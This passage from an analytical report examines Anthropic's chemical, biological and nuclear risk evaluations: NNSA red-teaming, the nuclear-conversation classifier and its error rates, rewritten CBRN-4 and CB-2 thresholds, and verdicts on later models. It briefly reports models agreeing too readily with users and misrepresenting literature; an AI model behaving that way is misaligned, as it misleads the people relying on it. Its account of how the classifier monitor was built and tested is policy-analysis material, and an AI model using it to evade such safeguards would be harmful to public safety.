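Anthropic ran no internal tests for nuclear or radiological risks either. It left them to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 date this partnership to February 2024, but Anthropic dated it to April 2024 in an August 2025 announcement. February may be the date of a formal agreement, and April the start of testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

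To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decisions with only a summary of the nuclear evidence. Anthropic does not publish the results.

Anthropic used the same paragraph about NNSA in the cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The paragraph does not name any model that NNSA tested or give the date of any test, so readers can't tell whether NNSA examined Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 before release, or what it concluded.

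This arrangement makes sense because NNSA can write a good test and recognize a dangerous answer. A private company would struggle to do either, since it doesn't know which details of weapons design are secret. The omission matters less for CBRN-4, because the working definition of that threshold covers only biology. For CBRN-3, the public has to take the nuclear and radiological parts of each verdict on trust.

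### The nuclear classifier

The partnership produced one tool with published results, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, the month it released Opus 4.1. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

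After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could read without access to classified material. Anthropic built the classifier from that list. It could not share users' conversations with NNSA, so it generated artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The two then repeated the process to improve the classifier.

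In preliminary testing, Anthropic found that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80, so the perfect result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

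Even a low rate of false alarms matters because few real conversations are harmful. If one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 100,000 conversations would produce about 95 correct flags and about 999 mistaken ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

Anthropic did see false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those prompts were deliberately worrying, though, and a real attacker would probably try to be less obvious.

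Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a more basic objection in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

If she is right, the classifier is of little use, but the models are also less dangerous in this area. But a model without secret information could still help by collecting and explaining public information, which is the kind of help that red teamers found most useful in biology. NNSA is well qualified to judge how far public information could take someone towards a nuclear weapon, and its unpublished results may be relevant.

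A political dispute later put the partnership in doubt. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cited the August classifier project as one of the government's ties to the company. The order did not necessarily prevent agencies from testing the technology. In June, Winnipeg Free Press described recent cooperation between Anthropic and federal agencies, but that work was about cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that the nuclear testing continued.

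### Should biology come first?

Anthropic says it puts biology first because it focuses on the risks "with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". A contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, while a chemical attack mostly harms people nearby. Nuclear weapons can also kill on a huge scale, but they need material that is very hard to get, so information from a model helps less. Testing time before each release is limited, so it makes sense to spend most of it on biology.

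PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked malicious uses, including research that could have led to biological weapons. That supports taking biology seriously, but it is weak evidence that biology is a bigger problem than chemistry, because a company tends to find more misuse in the area it watches most closely.

The case against focusing on biological weapons is that risk depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, as well as how many people it could kill. If a biological attack would kill 100 times as many people as a chemical one, but a novice using the model were 100 times less likely to succeed at it, the expected number of deaths would be the same. Anthropic has not published estimates that would allow this comparison. Its definition of a catastrophe also includes a single incident that kills thousands of people, which doesn't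 require a pandemic.

These arguments justify testing biology more thoroughly than chemistry, but not leaving chemistry out of the internal tests. The exercise for Mythos Preview needed only two chemical weapons experts, and Anthropic could have tried something similar before it released Haiku 4.5 without classifiers. It could also have said in its verdicts that the published evidence covered only biology. The thresholds that replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 in 2026 name only chemical and biological weapons, which is closer to what Anthropic itself tests.

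## The state-program threshold and its replacement in 2026

Anthropic concluded that all four models were below CBRN-4, so the value of those conclusions depends on what the threshold meant. Anthropic added it in version 2.1 of the policy, effective March 31, 2025, to mark the point at which ASL-3 would no longer be enough. Less than eleven months later, the company replaced it with a threshold that differs in nearly every part.

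### Three descriptions of CBRN-4

The main text of versions 2.1 and 2.2 starts from a state program that already has expert teams. Anthropic gave three examples of substantial help, any one of which would be enough: designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

The working definition in the appendix starts much lower, with entry-level PhD biologists, and ends at a world-class team. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described the danger in yet another way, as a model that could make a second-tier state bioweapons program as successful as a first-tier one.

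A model could fit one of these descriptions and not the others. For example, a model that halved the time a program's experts spent on routine analysis might count as greatly speeding up existing work, but it would not turn recent graduates into a world-class team. It also might not lift a second-tier program if something other than slow analysis was holding the program back. The main text's description is probably the easiest of the three to meet, and the appendix's the hardest. None of the published tests involved anything like a second-tier program.

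### What has held state programs back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She also studied the records of other programs, including Iraq's and South Africa's. These programs rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. She concluded that the main obstacle was a shortage of expertise rather than of materials or equipment.

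Living organisms respond to small differences in handling, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory can fail in another. Much of the knowledge missing from written procedures is tacit, and people pass it on by working side by side. One Soviet production plant had detailed instructions from the military site that had developed a weapon, but it still needed several years and specialists from that site to reproduce the product.

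Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives as much weight to organization. Scientists learn faster when they stay together, share their failures and can get help from people in other fields. Secrecy makes this harder. A covert program divides its staff so that few people see the whole, but this also separates people who could solve each other's problems. Authoritarian managers make matters worse, because staff who fear punishment hide bad results.

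This history is an imperfect guide to the present. Researchers can study only the programs that came to light, and the best-documented ones ended decades ago, before laboratories could order DNA cheaply. The Soviet Union also built a very large arsenal despite these handicaps, by employing tens of thousands of people. But the record shows that a program can have money, equipment and written instructions and still fail.

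### Which of these limits a model could ease

A language model could help most with knowledge that someone has written down but the program's staff have not found or understood. It can summarize an unfamiliar field in minutes and suggest why an experiment failed. It might also undo some of the damage that secrecy causes, because a scientist in a closed compartment could ask it about a neighboring discipline without revealing anything to a colleague.

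It could help much less with hands-on skill, and not at all with a government that keeps changing its priorities. It might even worsen the problem of hidden failures in an organization where subordinates already avoid disagreeing. The experts who tested Opus 4.6 found that it agreed too readily with users.

How much a program gains also depends on its staff's expertise. In its October 2026 summary of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed, and that it sometimes misrepresented the literature because it had relied on papers' abstracts. A first-tier program would catch more of these mistakes than a second-tier one, so second-tier programs, which Anthropic was most worried about, may benefit less.

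Most of Anthropic's biology tests have little bearing on whether a model could help a state program. The Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the May 2025 trial of acquisition plans all measure whether a model can supply knowledge or planning ability that a novice lacks. A state program already employs people with much of that knowledge, so a high score may show only that the model knows what the staff know. A low score is not very reassuring either, because the program may need other help, such as connecting ideas from different fields. Even the trial with PhD-level biologists gave individuals 16 hours each, while the historical failures arose in large organizations over years.

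To design better tests, Anthropic would need to know where state programs get stuck today. In the Opus 4.5 card, it blamed its limited understanding partly on restricted access to information. There is little public evidence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. That is evidence that such programs exist, but it doesn't show which problems they have failed to solve. A government has good reason to keep those problems secret, since a list of them would tell a hostile program what to work on.

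The nuclear partnership, in which government officials do the testing, suggests a way around this, though at the same cost in transparency.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the structure of levels above ASL-3. It said it had expected capability thresholds to mark clear points when it could show other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. Instead it found itself in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", with biology as its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

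Another problem, Anthropic wrote, was that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. As an example, it cited a report by the research organization RAND that grades the security of model weights on a five-step scale and describes the top step, SL5, as "currently not possible".

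In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that companies whose models can help make novel weapons have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one step below SL5. The impossibility of SL5 does not explain why Anthropic could not commit to SL4. SL4 may also be too hard for one company, but Anthropic would need to argue that separately.

The policy now has two columns for each threshold. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the second column unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

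Anthropic had already allowed for this possibility in a footnote to version 2.1. It might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer had to wait for such a competitor. It said the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

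An Anthropic employee who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 has said that the policies' first goal was to create "forcing functions", commitments that make a company work urgently on safeguards. ASL-3 seems to have worked this way, because Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with it. CBRN-4 was a weaker forcing function, because there was no written ASL-4 standard for Anthropic's engineers to build towards.

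GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It welcomed the regular Risk Reports and the published safety goals but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

### Old and new wordings

CBRN-3 became CB-1. It still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapons must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and radiological and nuclear weapons are gone. CBRN-4 became CB-2, which Anthropic rewrote again three months later, in version 3.3:

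| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | CB-2 in version 3.0 (February 2026) | CB-2 in version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | "Substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons | "Significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and use them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to use |
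| Kind of weapon | Any CBRN weapon, with novel design as one example | Novel chemical or biological | Novel chemical or biological |
| Scale of harm | Not specified | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

The February change made the threshold easier to cross in one way and harder in two. A model could now cross it by helping any capable team, not only a state. But a model that helped a state produce known weapons much faster could have crossed CBRN-4 and would not cross CB-2. CB-2 also required harm far worse than a pandemic that killed millions of people.

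In May, Anthropic dropped the comparison with COVID-19, which made the threshold easier to meet, but it also made the threshold harder to meet by changing the kind of help required. The model now has to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the team has to be able to complete the entire process with it, whereas the February wording required only significant help.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a project has four stages, and a team has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A model raises the chance to 90% at three stages but does nothing for the fourth, which needs a rare specialist. The team's overall chance of success goes from 0.5⁴, or about 6%, to:

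0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36

The model has made success nearly six times as likely, which is significant help in the ordinary sense. But it does not replace the specialist, so it would fall short of the May threshold on a strict reading.

### Clarification or revision?

Anthropic has described the May change in different ways. In its list of policy versions, it wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, released two days after version 3.3 took effect, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the change under the heading of an "updated threshold".

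ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the passage from the Opus 4.8 card in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic added that its past arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas noted that Anthropic made this judgment on its own and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree.

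Anthropic's reassurance that a model below the old threshold is also below the new one would hold even if the new threshold were higher. To show that it had not raised the threshold, Anthropic would have to argue the reverse, that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

The first major test came in June, with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote there that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the February wording, under which a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help capable teams. However, the February threshold also required the weapons to be far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not specify what kind of weapon it had in mind for Mythos 5. Still,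 a reader who had only the February wording could reasonably have expected Anthropic to conclude that the model crossed CB-2.

Anthropic's description has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine, and no company could apply it consistently without deciding what it meant. Anthropic also seems to have cared about scarce expertise before it changed the text. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview in April identified a weakness in work that needed a new approach, which is the kind of work a leading specialist does. The new wording may therefore describe how Anthropic was already making the decision. However, a model must provide more help to meet the new threshold than the old one, and Anthropic published the change shortly before releasing a model that might have crossed the old threshold.

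### Verdicts on later models

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 under CBRN-4, in February 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the third version of the policy, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary. Anthropic found that none of these models crossed the upper threshold:

| Model | Released | Threshold | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
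| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CBRN-4 | Useful for research and brainstorming, but no consistent new insights |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-2, February wording | Good at combining published research, weaker at new approaches |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-2, May wording | A "much less clear" judgment than before |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-2, May wording | Not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 |
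| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-2, May wording | Weak new ideas and poor strategic judgment |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-2, May wording | No improvement on the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-2, May wording | Poor judgment of what is new and which details matter |

Anthropic used to say it could not rule out that its models had dangerous capabilities with known weapons, and it now assumes that they do. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same unofficial summary, reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it uses the same phrase for most of the later models. In its summary of Mythos 5.1, it still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. It also rated the remaining risk from known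 weapons as "low but not negligible", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons "with some uncertainty". It identified rare expert talent as the limiting factor, which broadly agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. However, she describes expertise as something that an organization builds and can lose, while the May threshold is framed around a person whom a team recruits. A program might have an excellent specialist, or a model that imitates one, and still fail because its compartmentalized teams don't share information.

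The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, has the most detailed evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work with the model on stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, participants had two days, so the model made them faster by a factor of about:

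15 / 2 = 7.5

Participants were even more impressed, with 27 of the 32 people in the two exercises reporting that they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so participants were much faster at producing plans that graders did not expect to work. The estimate of time saved also depends on the problem. Graders had estimated that Mythos 5, an earlier and weaker model, saved 72.5 days on the plant biology exercise.

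The March 2025 wording gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one of its three examples, so a sevenfold speedup would have been a serious concern. The May 2026 wording counts speed only if it lets a team do without the specialist. Anthropic could have found the same results much harder to dismiss under the earlier wording.

Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes as thezvi, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had not crossed CB-2. But he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict, and doubted that Anthropic's method would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' usual failures.

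The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* pointed out that the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. This is a weakness, because a company can run only a few such tests before each release. The historical record suggests that it is also hard to avoid, because no multiple-choice test can show whether a team could do without a leading specialist.

### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

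gentic.news' *Anthropic’s CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement push verdicts towards "not crossed". If the tests can't show that a model has passed a threshold, the company concludes that it hasn't. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, so that a company would have to respond to partial evidence.

Version 2.2 was meant to prevent this by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed CBRN-3 unless it could show otherwise. Uncertainty has not led Anthropic to treat models as having crossed CB-2, but it has affected their safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 broader biology protections, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. In version 3.0, it had planned a similar response to CB-2, applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

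Anthropic has therefore created something like an intermediate level in practice, but has not published a definition of it. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower protections, and it is not always clear why. In its summary of Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic estimated that the model's ability to help with novel weapons was similar to or below that of Opus 5. In its summary of Haiku 5.5, on the same page, it placed Haiku "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 was stronger than Opus 5. Outsiders could check which models should get the narrower protections if Anthropic published a criterion.

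### What this implies for the 2025 verdicts

The later verdicts strongly support the claim that none of the four 2025 models would cross CB-2 as Anthropic now defines it. Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than Opus 4.5, so if it can't take the place of a leading specialist, Opus 4.5 couldn't have either, and the three weaker models were even further from doing so.

They give less support to Anthropic's 2025 claim, because CBRN-4 also covered substantial acceleration. The most direct check is the Opus 4.6 assessment, in which Anthropic applied the old threshold to a newer model and again found that it fell short. But Anthropic relied on many of the same tests, so anything missed in the first assessment was probably missed in the second.

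By June 2026, seven months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic believed that one of its models could significantly uplift well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. That ability probably developed gradually, and the red teaming and virology trial of Opus 4.5 had already shown early signs of it. Opus 4.5 was probably still below CBRN-4, given the critical failures in the trial's protocols, but describing it as "significantly far away" from that threshold looks too confident in light of the later record.

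The consequences of finding that a model has reached the threshold have also changed. In 2025, a model at CBRN-4 would have had to wait for the ASL-4 standard, which had not been written. In 2026, a model at CB-2 would need broader protections that Anthropic already applies to its strongest public models, and Anthropic would also need to work on warning policymakers about the most worrying threats. These consequences are less severe for Anthropic, but it now has to find more before concluding that a model has reached the threshold.
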